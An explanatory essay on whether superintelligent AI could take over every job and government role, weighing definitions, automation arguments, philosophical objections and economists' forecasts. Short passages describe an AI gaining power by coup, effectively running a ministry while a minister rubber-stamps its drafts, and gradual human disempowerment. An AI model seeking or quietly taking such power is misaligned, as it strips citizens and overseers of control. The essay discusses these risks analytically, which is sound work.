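# Could superintelligent AI take over every economic role, including government?

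## What it would mean for AI to take over every role

Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every cognitive task. Nobody has built it yet, though many leading AI companies say they intend to. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much human work it could take over. Some think it could take over every job, from stacking shelves to running companies, courts and ministries. Others think people would keep some positions however capable the machines became, either because a machine could not fill them or because it would have no right to.

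Much of this disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things. "AI could do the finance minister's job" might mean that software could write a better budget than the minister, or that a country could swear the software into office. Someone could believe the first claim and find the second absurd.

### Superintelligence

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes it as a mind, built in whatever way, that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". *AI as IA* (2025), a work on using AI to extend human thinking, repeats this definition, along with Bostrom's narrower idea of a "domain-specific" superintelligence, which vastly outdoes people in one field and is no use outside it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly describes AI "vastly better than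 humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures, uses very similar wording. It calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

All of these definitions contain a hedge, such as "virtually all", "nearly all" or "essentially all". The hedge is harmless for most purposes, but it matters here because a machine that beats everyone at nearly every task might still lack the one ability that some particular role depends on. The word "cognitive" also leaves out physical work. A system could fit any of these definitions without the hands needed to wire a house.

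The term has also gained a second meaning in the United States. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The order kept the existing legal definition of AI, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans have set, so it would include a tax office's fraud filter. An American official who says the government already uses Super Intelligence could therefore be right, but that has no bearing on whether a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could govern.

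### Tasks, roles and full automation

A task is a unit of work with a recognisable output, such as drafting a contract clause or stacking a shelf. A role is a position someone holds, which combines a changing set of tasks with discretion, relationships and accountability for results. Ordering milk is one of a shop manager's tasks, but the role also includes answering to the owner when the shop runs out.

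Firms tend to automate one task at a time. *The Turing Trap* (2022), an essay on the economics of human-like AI, explains that using a machine for one of a worker's tasks is easy to test and measure, and doesn't require the firm to understand how the different parts of the work depend on each other. A long record of successful task automation is therefore weaker evidence that AI can take over whole roles than it seems, because firms chose the tasks that were easiest to separate from the rest of the work.

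The list of tasks also changes over time. The same essay imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had built machines, 3,500 years ago, that did all the work his fellow Greeks were doing. That work would not have included programming or dentistry with anaesthetic. So "AI can do every task" could refer to today's tasks or also to tasks nobody has thought of yet, and only the broader reading supports a claim about every role. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI on remote freelance work, gives a reason to take the broader reading seriously. Electronic calculators replaced human calculators but could not do the jobs those workers moved to, because the machines lacked people's general cognitive skills. An AI that could do all current remote work would probably have many of those skills, and could take new jobs as they appeared.

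Full automation means that machines can do all work better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses them for it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) ranks tasks by complexity, measured as the amount of computation a machine needs to perform them. Machines can do the tasks below a certain threshold of complexity, and that threshold rises over time. If there is a most complex task that humans perform, full automation arrives when the threshold passes it. If there is no limit to the complexity of human work, some work will always lie above the threshold, however far it rises. This ranking is useful for tasks, but it is much less clear how to measure the computation needed for a responsibility such as being answerable to a parliament.

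AI researchers seem undecided about whether a job is just its tasks. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when the same would hold for every occupation. The pooled forecasts gave even odds for all tasks by 2047 and for all occupations by 2116.

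If an occupation is only a set of tasks, the forecasts for tasks and occupations should not be 69 years apart. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also found a gap of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. It could be purely a framing effect, since the occupations group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have made automation seem slower. Respondents may have pictured physical work for occupations and desk work for tasks. Or they may have predicted when employers would actually use the machines, despite an instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". The forecasts are also three years old, which is a long time in this field. The gap does not show that roles really are harder to automate, but it does show that forecasts can differ by decades depending on whether the question is about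 tasks or occupations.

### Four claims that get run together

When someone says AI could take over every role, there are at least four things they might mean:

1. AI could do each task.
2. AI could fill the role.
3. People would give AI the role.
4. AI could hold the role legitimately.

Each of these can be true while the next is false.

A machine could plausibly remember all the testimony in a three-week trial and weigh it more carefully than twelve human jurors. It would have done a juror's tasks without being a juror, because a jury is supposed to consist of the defendant's fellow citizens. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to set aside cases like this, where being human is itself the advantage. A legislature could change the rule, but better performance alone would not put a machine on the jury. There is a deeper dispute about whether everything in a role, including discretion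 and trust, could be described as a set of tasks.

Machines may not be given every role they are able to fill. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) considers a scenario in which cheap machines could substitute for almost all human labour, but a footnote makes an exception for cases where buyers specifically want human work, such as handmade goods. Laws, professional bodies and habit can also keep machines out.

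Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), however, argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that companies will have little choice but to replace people with AI. A firm that keeps its human staff while rivals switch to AI would be outcompeted, like a clothing company that kept using manual looms. The argument is strong for clothing companies but weaker for a finance ministry, because no rival ministry competes for its taxpayers. They make a parallel argument for armies, where the competitor is another state and the pressure is at least as severe.

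Finally, a machine might hold a role without having a right to it. Legitimacy here can mean either a ruler's right to rule or the public's belief in that right. A general who seizes the treasury controls the money but has no right to it. A machine could likewise gain power through a coup, or through a vote by a parliament that had no authority to give that power away. The public might also trust a machine and believe it has the right to rule when it doesn't.

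The claims also don't have to come true in order, since a government can give a role to a system that does the work badly.

### A finance minister

Much of a finance minister's week in a parliamentary democracy consists of tasks. The minister forecasts how the economy will do next year, how much tax will come in, and what the debt will cost. The minister also drafts a budget that fits several hundred competing demands into one total, negotiates with colleagues who want more money and lenders who want reassurance, and explains the result to opponents in parliament.

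Suppose a superintelligence does each of a minister's tasks better than any minister ever has. This is easy to imagine for forecasting, because anyone can check the forecasts against the real numbers a year later. It is harder to imagine for negotiating, because a colleague gives way partly because the minister's arguments are good and partly because the minister can cut the colleague's funding. A brilliant negotiator without the authority to make binding decisions will do worse than a mediocre one with the power to say no. So how well the AI performs even individual tasks depends somewhat on whether it already holds the office.

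The minister's role also includes powers and responsibilities that are not tasks. The minister's signature can release public money because the law gives it that effect. A forger could produce an identical signature, but it would not release the money. The minister also answers to voters, who can punish the government for a bad budget, and can lose the job if the prime minister dismisses them or parliament brings down the whole government.

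Parliament could pass a law that gives an AI's approval the legal force of a minister's signature. Answerability is harder. A human minister who is dismissed loses a career and a reputation, but it is not obvious that a model loses anything when it is switched off. A defender of AI ministers can reply that the purpose of removal is to get a better minister, not to hurt the old one. On that view software does rather well, since it will not cling to office or undermine its successor, at least if it works as its makers intend. Which argument is stronger depends on what answerability is for, and people disagree about that.

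Whether to appoint an AI as finance minister is a political question, and politicians in the governing party who want the job would probably object. But an AI could also take over the role without being appointed. The minister could stay in office and sign whatever the AI drafts, because the document is nine hundred pages long and the last five were excellent. The minister would still formally hold the role, but the AI would be making the decisions.

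The remaining question is whether government by AI would be legitimate. Even if parliament lawfully appointed the AI by a clear majority and its budgets were good, a pensioner whose income it had cut to give parents of small children more might still ask what entitles a machine to make that trade. One answer is that elected politicians chose to delegate the decision, as they already delegate interest rates to central bankers. The pensioner might accept that answer for a forecast but not for a choice between pensioners and parents, because more accurate calculation does not settle who should lose out.

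### What government covers

A finance minister is only one small part of "government and the management of society", which covers at least five functions: making rules, administering them, judging disputes, using force and setting society's aims. A single unpaid tax bill can involve all five. Parliament passed the tax law, and the tax office worked out what the household owes. If the household disputes the sum, a court decides. If it loses and still refuses to pay, officers take its car. The tax was set in the first place because somebody decided that better hospitals were worth higher taxes.

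The finance minister administers, proposes rules and strongly influences the country's aims, but does not try cases or arrest people. A person can consistently judge the four claims differently for each function. Someone might be happy for a machine to assess tax but horrified if one commanded the police. Someone else might accept a machine judge for parking fines but insist that only people set the country's aims.

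Bostrom and colleagues use "governance" to include the norms and arrangements that come from technology firms, investors and charities as well as from states. In this wider sense of governance, an AI could gain a good deal of power over how people live without holding public office.

### AI in December 2026

No AI system today is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, but the best ones do a great deal of skilled work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models for the evaluation group METR by the length of task they complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reach up to 27 hours, and on METR's largely software tasks the length doubles about every 3.6 months. Models are weaker at work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom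 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. Without help, the company's agents are less reliable even on single tasks, which are easier than a whole job. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and had a 75% failure rate on complex coding for inference, the running of trained models.

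### The main positions

People who expect machines to take over every role usually argue that a system that can learn whatever a person can learn does not need a separate invention for each job. Critics reply that a role requires things that no amount of skill can provide. Economists separately disagree about whether people could still earn wages under full automation, and some point to jobs where the customer may want a human.

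Positions on government are further apart. Supporters of a handover, meaning a deliberate transfer of final decisions about society from humans to AI, think a well-made machine would govern better than people do. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows the dispute over this among AI companies and their critics in late 2026. Some opponents think no machine could ever know enough to run a society. Others accept that a machine could know enough but think it would have no right to govern. Some people doubt that anyone will make a decision at all. They expect gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over their institutions as AI replaces people in many small steps.

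## The argument that any activity can be automated

The claim that machines could do all human work usually comes from an argument about physics, with very little economics in it:

1. Everything people do is a physical process in a brain and a body.
2. For any such process, it is possible to build some system that matches it or does better.
3. A superintelligence could design whatever system is missing.
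4. Any new kind of work is also an activity, so the same reasoning covers it.

If all of this is true, machines could take over every activity, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't require examining each job separately.

### Turing, Simon and Good

Most parts of this argument come from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether someone exchanging typed messages with a person and a machine could tell which was which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. He also hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for these views,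 and spent much of the paper answering objections to them.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do." By 1985, according to AGIRecord, a catalogue of failed AI predictions, no machine had come close and the field was in a slump. Simon's mistake about the timing is little evidence about whether machines could eventually do all human work. The argument's four premises contain no dates, so any prediction of when this will happen needs further assumptions.

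The statistician I. J. Good presented the step about design in the same year, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good called it the last invention people would ever need to make.

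### Whether everything people do is physical

Most people who argue about AI accept this premise, including some who think machines will never match us. For example, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes its position as a version of strict materialism.

The traditional alternative is that thinking belongs to an immortal soul, which God gives to people but not to machines. Turing replied that this oddly limits an all-powerful God, who could presumably give a soul to an elephant or a machine. Someone who believes in souls may not be persuaded, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle the question.

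The premise covers physical as well as mental work. Midwives work with their hands, so a computer alone could not do their job, however capable its software. The argument therefore requires some of the systems to be robots.

### Whether a built system could match a brain

People usually support this premise with the theory of computability. A function is computable if a person could work it out by following fixed rules, given unlimited paper and time. Turing showed that one "universal" machine, with the right instructions and enough storage, can mimic any machine that moves in definite steps between definite states. This is why the same computer can play chess and prepare tax returns.

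Turing acknowledged that the brain, unlike a digital computer, is not a discrete-state machine. A nerve impulse can be slightly larger or smaller, and a slight difference can have big effects. But a machine can match what something does without copying every detail of how it does it. Turing's example was the differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine of the time. A digital computer could not predict exactly what value the analyser would give for pi, but it could choose at random among values like 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15, with sensible probabilities, and a questioner would struggle to tell the two machines apart.

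The physicist David Deutsch proposed a much stronger principle in 1985, that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If that is right, and the brain is such a system, a computer could simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith correctly object that nobody has proved the principle.

Supporters can also point out that the brain is made of ordinary matter and can write symphonies, so nothing in physics forbids matter from doing so. The most literal way to use this fact would be to copy a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces a brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail, from a simulation, which reproduces only its outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, the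 model would probably make something up, while an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. The largest brain map so far covers the nervous system of a male fruit fly, with just over 166,000 neurons, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). A human brain has 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many. A map also shows only how the neurons connect, and building an emulation requires knowing what they do. Zanichelli and colleagues write that, as of 2025, no method had recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Nobody knows which biological details an emulation could safely leave out, either. The startup Eon Systems claims to have put an emulated fly brain into a simulated body, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes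 that the company had not released the part connecting the brain to the body.

The existence proof is also limited, because people already produce general intelligence by having children. Turing noticed this problem when he defined "machine". He excluded people "born in the usual manner", then worried that an engineer might grow a whole person from a single skin cell, and finally allowed only digital computers. The brain proves that nature can grow general intelligence from cells, but not that engineers can make it out of silicon, although nobody has found a good reason why the material should matter.

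The premise also includes the phrase "or does better". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with today's methods, makes a good case for this narrower point. MIRI's *The Problem* notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that engineers can add more transistors, whereas the birth canal limits the size of a baby's head. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Running a ministry is very different from playing Go, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had already produced the best mind that physics allows.

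### Possible, buildable and worth building

Even if a machine is possible in principle, people may not be able to build it or may not want to pay for it. Mapping a mouse's brain, for example, is physically possible but may be too expensive to fund. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping all 70 million neurons would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the results. Such costs can fall substantially. The first complete map of a worm's nervous system cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron.

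Brain emulation would be a strange way to automate most work. A company that wants its accounts done does not need a copy of an accountant's whole brain, and today's AI systems do a great deal of skilled work without being copies of anybody. Emulation supports the argument as evidence that any activity could be automated, even if nobody ever builds an emulation.

The premise about design is meant to show that a superintelligence could build any machine that is possible in principle. Good reasons that a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity must also surpass them at designing machines. That much is hard to fault, but some possible machines may be too hard even for a superintelligence to design. Design also takes trial and error. To produce a robot that lifts frail patients out of bed, even a superintelligence would have to find out how frail patients react to being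 lifted, and some early versions would probably be bad at it. This gives more reason to expect delay than failure, since human engineers work under the same handicap and often succeed.

The premise also assumes that a superintelligence exists, so it does not answer someone who thinks that nobody can build one. Good believed that designing one would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought. AI companies have not waited for that understanding. According to MIRI, developers "grow" their systems through training and cannot explain why a system makes a given choice. In 1950, Turing had already allowed for machines that worked in ways their builders could not satisfactorily describe.

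Whether a machine is worth building depends on what its work costs compared with human work, and the four premises leave out cost. A superintelligence might design an excellent robot for tuning church organs that nobody buys, because there are few organs and human tuners charge little.

The premise about new work adds the least to the argument. If machines could do every activity, they could also do the ones people invent next year, except those that only count when a human does them, such as winning a women's marathon. The premise is useful mainly as a reply to the historical point that automation has always created new jobs. But it has no timetable either, so if new kinds of work appeared faster than machines could learn them, people could stay employed indefinitely by moving to the newest work.

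### Whether machines can originate anything

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Turing answered that Lovelace had seen no evidence of an original machine, but that this did not mean there could never be one. The Analytical Engine was also a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have mimicked any step-by-step machine that could be original. Turing added that machines often surprised him, because people who set up a rule do not see all its consequences at once. And the teacher of a machine that learns would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so it is odd to say that such a machine only does what we know how to order.

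In 1950 this argument was about imagined machines, but by 2026 there were real ones to examine. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works for the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that allows a computer to check every step. A day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

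Claude cannot have copied this proof from its training data, because no such proof existed. Earlier in the year, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had reported that neither people nor AI had made any progress on the hypothesis. The article was about a different result on prime numbers, which Claude had produced after being asked to settle the hypothesis and failing. Lovelace's description fits that result badly, since nobody had ordered it and Anthropic called it an "unintended byproduct" of the request.

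A sceptic could say, with some justification, that Alpöge supplied the originality. He spent months on the proof, and *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes how he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. But he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The objection is much weaker for the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt, according to the round-up in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution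 on the same day as the Riemann proof.

A better objection is that these machines have not explained much. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof and got more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but mostly don't know why. People had also posed both problems long before. Deciding what to ask is creative work too, and the machines have a weaker record at it, as METR's staff found when models designed tests for them. In the fruit-fly project, AI software traced the neurons, which was valuable but not very original, and people then spent years checking the results.

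Still, the claim that machines cannot create anything new is now false as a description of what they produce. One could argue instead that real creation requires feeling, as the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson did in 1949 when he demanded a machine that wrote sonnets because of emotions it felt. He may have been right about what makes a sonnet worth reading, but an employer who wants a theorem can get it from a machine whether or not the machine feels anything.

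### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's shows that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the idea. Gödel had proved that any consistent set of axioms and rules strong enough for simple arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Lucas reasoned that a machine is a physical version of such a system, so for any machine there is a statement, called its Gödel sentence, that it cannot prove. He argued that a human can see that this sentence is true, so the human is not that machine. Penrose stated the conclusion about a machine called F: "I deduce that I cannot be F after all." *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes this line and argues against the reasoning.

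Turing had answered a version of this argument before Lucas published it. He wrote that although mathematicians have proved that machines have limits, nobody has proved that people lack them. He added that someone who catches out one machine has not caught out all of them, and that a cleverer machine might catch out the first one too. In another passage, which *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes, he pointed out that the argument assumes a machine that never makes errors, which is "not a requirement for intelligence".

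The weak step in the argument is the claim that the human can see that the sentence is true. To know that, the human has to know that the system is consistent, and nobody could check this for something as complicated as a brain. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) presents Penrose's response, which is that mathematicians are not blindly following some unfathomable algorithm, so their procedures "ought all to be knowable". But this assumes that mathematicians' minds work as he says, which is the point in dispute.

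The argument would also save very few jobs. Nobody earns a living by recognising the Gödel sentences of particular computers.

### Skill that nobody can write down

People know how to do many things that they cannot explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made this point about skills like riding a bicycle. Another philosopher, Hubert Dreyfus, argued that human experts do not work by following rules, so programmers could never capture expertise by writing rules down.

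This was a good objection to the AI of its day. The earliest researchers had wondered how they could make a machine think like a human without knowing how humans think. Most expected to overcome this problem within a few years, according to a history that Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes, but they did not manage to. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play "even amateur chess", which was true at the time, as RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) acknowledges.

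Turing had discussed a similar objection, using the example of a traffic light that shows red and green at once. He agreed that nobody could write rules to cover every such case. But he distinguished the rules that people consciously follow from the laws of nature that govern their bodies. A driver may have no rule for the broken light, but their body still follows the laws of nature when they respond to it.

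Learning from data avoids this problem because nobody has to write the rule down. Programmers give the system examples, or a score for each attempt, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until the results improve. Often nobody can find the rule afterwards. Turing suggested much the same approach when he proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, started from random play and within three days could beat any human, without training on human games.

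The remaining objection is about data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness, and that no suitable training data for it could ever exist. Go is an easy case because the rules determine who has won and a program can practise against itself. An AI midwife could not practise on a million births, but human midwives become good after far fewer, so a million can't be necessary. Human midwives do start with a body and many years of experience of other people, and it is an open question how much of that engineers could replace.

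### Systems that mathematics cannot model

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) make the most ambitious objection to the argument. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They say human intelligence comes from a complex system, meaning one that keeps evolving, depends on context and never settles into a fixed set of possible states. Computers run mathematical models, which can describe such a system only in part, so they conclude that no computer can reproduce what such a system does.

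The main technical idea is ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if you can learn the average across all cases by watching one case for long enough. In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters in which each round of a gamble multiplies your money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over a very large number of players, the money grows by 5% a round. But if you start with £100, win once and lose once, you have £90. If you keep playing, you will almost certainly lose nearly everything, so you can learn very little about your own future from the average.

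Machine learning has a related weakness. Its guarantees hold only when the data a system meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. If the world keeps changing, excellent results in training do not guarantee good performance later. Landgrebe and Smith think human life is always changing in this way.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023) argue in *Why machines do not understand* that nobody could ever obtain the equations and starting conditions for a brain, which has roughly 10^26 interacting particles. They do not claim that the brain is supernatural, and they even grant that if the mind were just a machine, emulating it would only be a matter of time. Their argument is a very strong objection to copying a brain in full physical detail.

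Landgrebe and Smith's argument is much weaker against the claim that some system could do the work. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to them, Rapaport (2024), a computer scientist at Smith's university, distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no possible mathematics can. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but their evidence supports only the first. They have no proof like Turing's proofs that no program can solve certain problems. When they rule out a future revolution in mathematics, they rely on the authority of Feynman and Heisenberg.

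Rapaport also asks why a machine would need a perfect model. Human drivers don't have one, and a self-driving car is good enough if it has fewer serious accidents than they do. *What Is a Machine?*, another reply to the book, objects that the book assumes today's kind of AI, a model trained on data and run on a digital computer, when other routes to AI are conceivable.

Landgrebe and Smith's own account of the human brain is the biggest problem for their position. They say the brain can respond sensibly to situations it has never met, without preparation. It does this without tracking 10^26 particles, so it must be possible to cope with a changing world while knowing very little about it. They would answer that the brain isn't running a mathematical model, and that a computer can do nothing else. But then they have to show that a partial model, which the machine keeps correcting, could never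 be good enough. They show only that such a model wouldn't be guaranteed to work, which is also true of human judgment.

Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger argument about flawed tests. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a popular coding test after auditing 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Landgrebe and Smith accept that failing a flawed test does not show that the ability is missing, but they predict that tests using truly new material would show that machines cannot handle sequences absent from their training. They published this prediction in October 2026, six weeks before the release of the Riemann proof, a very long sequence that nobody had written before.

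They could fairly reply that mathematics is the easiest field for a machine, because the axioms stay fixed and a computer can check each step. The proof is poor evidence that AI could handle a bank run, though their prediction covered more than bank runs.

### How much a sound argument would prove

The argument is probably sound if "could" only means that something is physically possible. None of the objections identifies an activity that a machine could never do, and the best one shows that one route, copying a brain, may be hopeless.

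If the argument is sound, it would establish the first of the four claims about AI and human work, that AI could do each task. It would not show when AI could do so or how much it would cost. Nor would it show that one system could do everything, since the premises would also hold if each activity required a different machine. Machines could take over most of the economy even if the argument failed. For example, if Landgrebe and Smith were right about conversation, that would not make accountants' jobs any safer from automation.

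The argument is also about activities, and some of what people do at work depends on their legal status. Copying the finance minister's signature perfectly, for example, would not give a machine the minister's legal authority to release public money.

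## Why doing every task may not be the same as filling every role

Even if machines could do every task, they might not fill every role, because employers and voters decide who fills a position, and a position may involve more than its tasks. Economists have faced a version of this problem when estimating how many jobs machines could take over. Their estimates have ranged from nearly half to none, mostly because they counted different things.

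### Why economists count tasks

Economists used to measure the demand for skill by the schooling of workers in each occupation. Schooling is a poor guide to automation, because a machine can do some of a graduate's work without a degree. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) looked instead at the tasks people do at work. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) distinguishes tasks from skills, which belong to the worker. A machine can often do a task without having the skills a worker would use. For example, cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work, although they could not check a signature or make small talk.

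The 2003 model divides tasks into two kinds. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, like monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. It is nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. In simplified notation, output is:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

R is routine work by people, C is work by computers, N is nonroutine work by people, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the nonroutine work matters. Computers and people are interchangeable in routine work, so firms switch to computers as they get cheaper. But the formula multiplies routine work by nonroutine work, so cheap computing also makes nonroutine workers more productive. If β is one half, quadrupling total routine work doubles what an extra hour of nonroutine work adds to output.

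This fitted American data from 1960 to 1998 quite well. Routine work declined from the 1970s onwards, especially in industries computerising quickly, and the model could explain about 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name, so many roles survived while their tasks changed.

The equation assumes that people will always have work to do, so it can't show whether they will. Computers appear only in the routine bracket, so if people do no nonroutine work, output is zero. This is a bad description of a superintelligence, though it was a reasonable description of computers in 2003, when the standard examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque.

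Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later added new tasks to the model. In their version, automation takes tasks away from workers while new tasks in which people have an advantage create work for them, so the total work for people can rise or fall. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) reviews this work and warns against treating a machine's ability to help with a task as a forecast of job losses. A firm still has to adopt the machine and reassign the task, and even then it may keep the worker.

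### 47%, 9% and none

Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) gives the best-known estimate, that about 47% of US employment was at risk of computerisation. They based it on a probability calculated for each of 702 occupations. They thought that pattern recognition had made the old line between routine and nonroutine tasks obsolete, and that with enough data, engineers could already automate almost anything except work that needed fine perception and handling of objects, creativity or social intelligence.

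Three years later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the share at 9%. They used survey data on what individual workers did, rather than assuming that everyone in an occupation had the same job. Many people in "automatable" occupations spent part of their time on things that were hard to automate, such as dealing with customers, so their jobs were safer than their occupation suggested.

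Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock applied a stricter test by asking whether machine learning could do all of an occupation's tasks. Brynjolfsson reports in *The Turing Trap* that they found no occupation among 950 where it could. Software might read a mammogram better than a radiologist, but the US government's job database listed 26 other tasks for radiologists, such as comforting a worried patient.

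All three results describe the technology of the 2010s and are now out of date. The differences between them are still useful because they came more from what was counted than from disagreement about what computers could do. One task that computers can't do is enough for an occupation to fail the 950-occupation test, but it barely changes the occupation's average.

An occupation can be rated highly automatable and still be expected to grow. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of computerisation. According to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano, the US now has 1.6 million of them, and the occupation is officially projected to grow by 5% through 2034. The same projections show the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks falling by 6%. Frey and Osborne, however, were estimating what computers could do, not what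 firms would choose to do.

### Forecasts for tasks and for occupations

The same problem probably affects the survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. Both questions excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, so if respondents followed the instructions, the 69-year gap can't come from a belief that some roles are reserved for people.

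Much of the gap may well come from the wording. Grace and colleagues also varied how they asked for dates. Some respondents gave the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed years, and their answers put the same point 34 years away. If a change that small can double the forecast wait, swapping "tasks" for "occupations" could do more. The occupations forecast also moved 48 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which suggests that respondents did not hold it very firmly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, lists the gap as a framing effect.

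But the gap also appears in the first survey in the series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers that survey, put the full automation of labour 122 years away, far later than the automation of all tasks. People may hear "every task" as "nearly every task", and think about the remaining tasks only when they picture a specific job, such as a surgeon's. A different survey fits this reading. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median answers were that machines could already do 21.5% of human tasks, with even odds of reaching 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50. The respondents therefore expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as going from 21.5% to 90%.

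AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two questions and suggests a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is a sensible summary if both questions are about the same event, but it is unclear whether they are.

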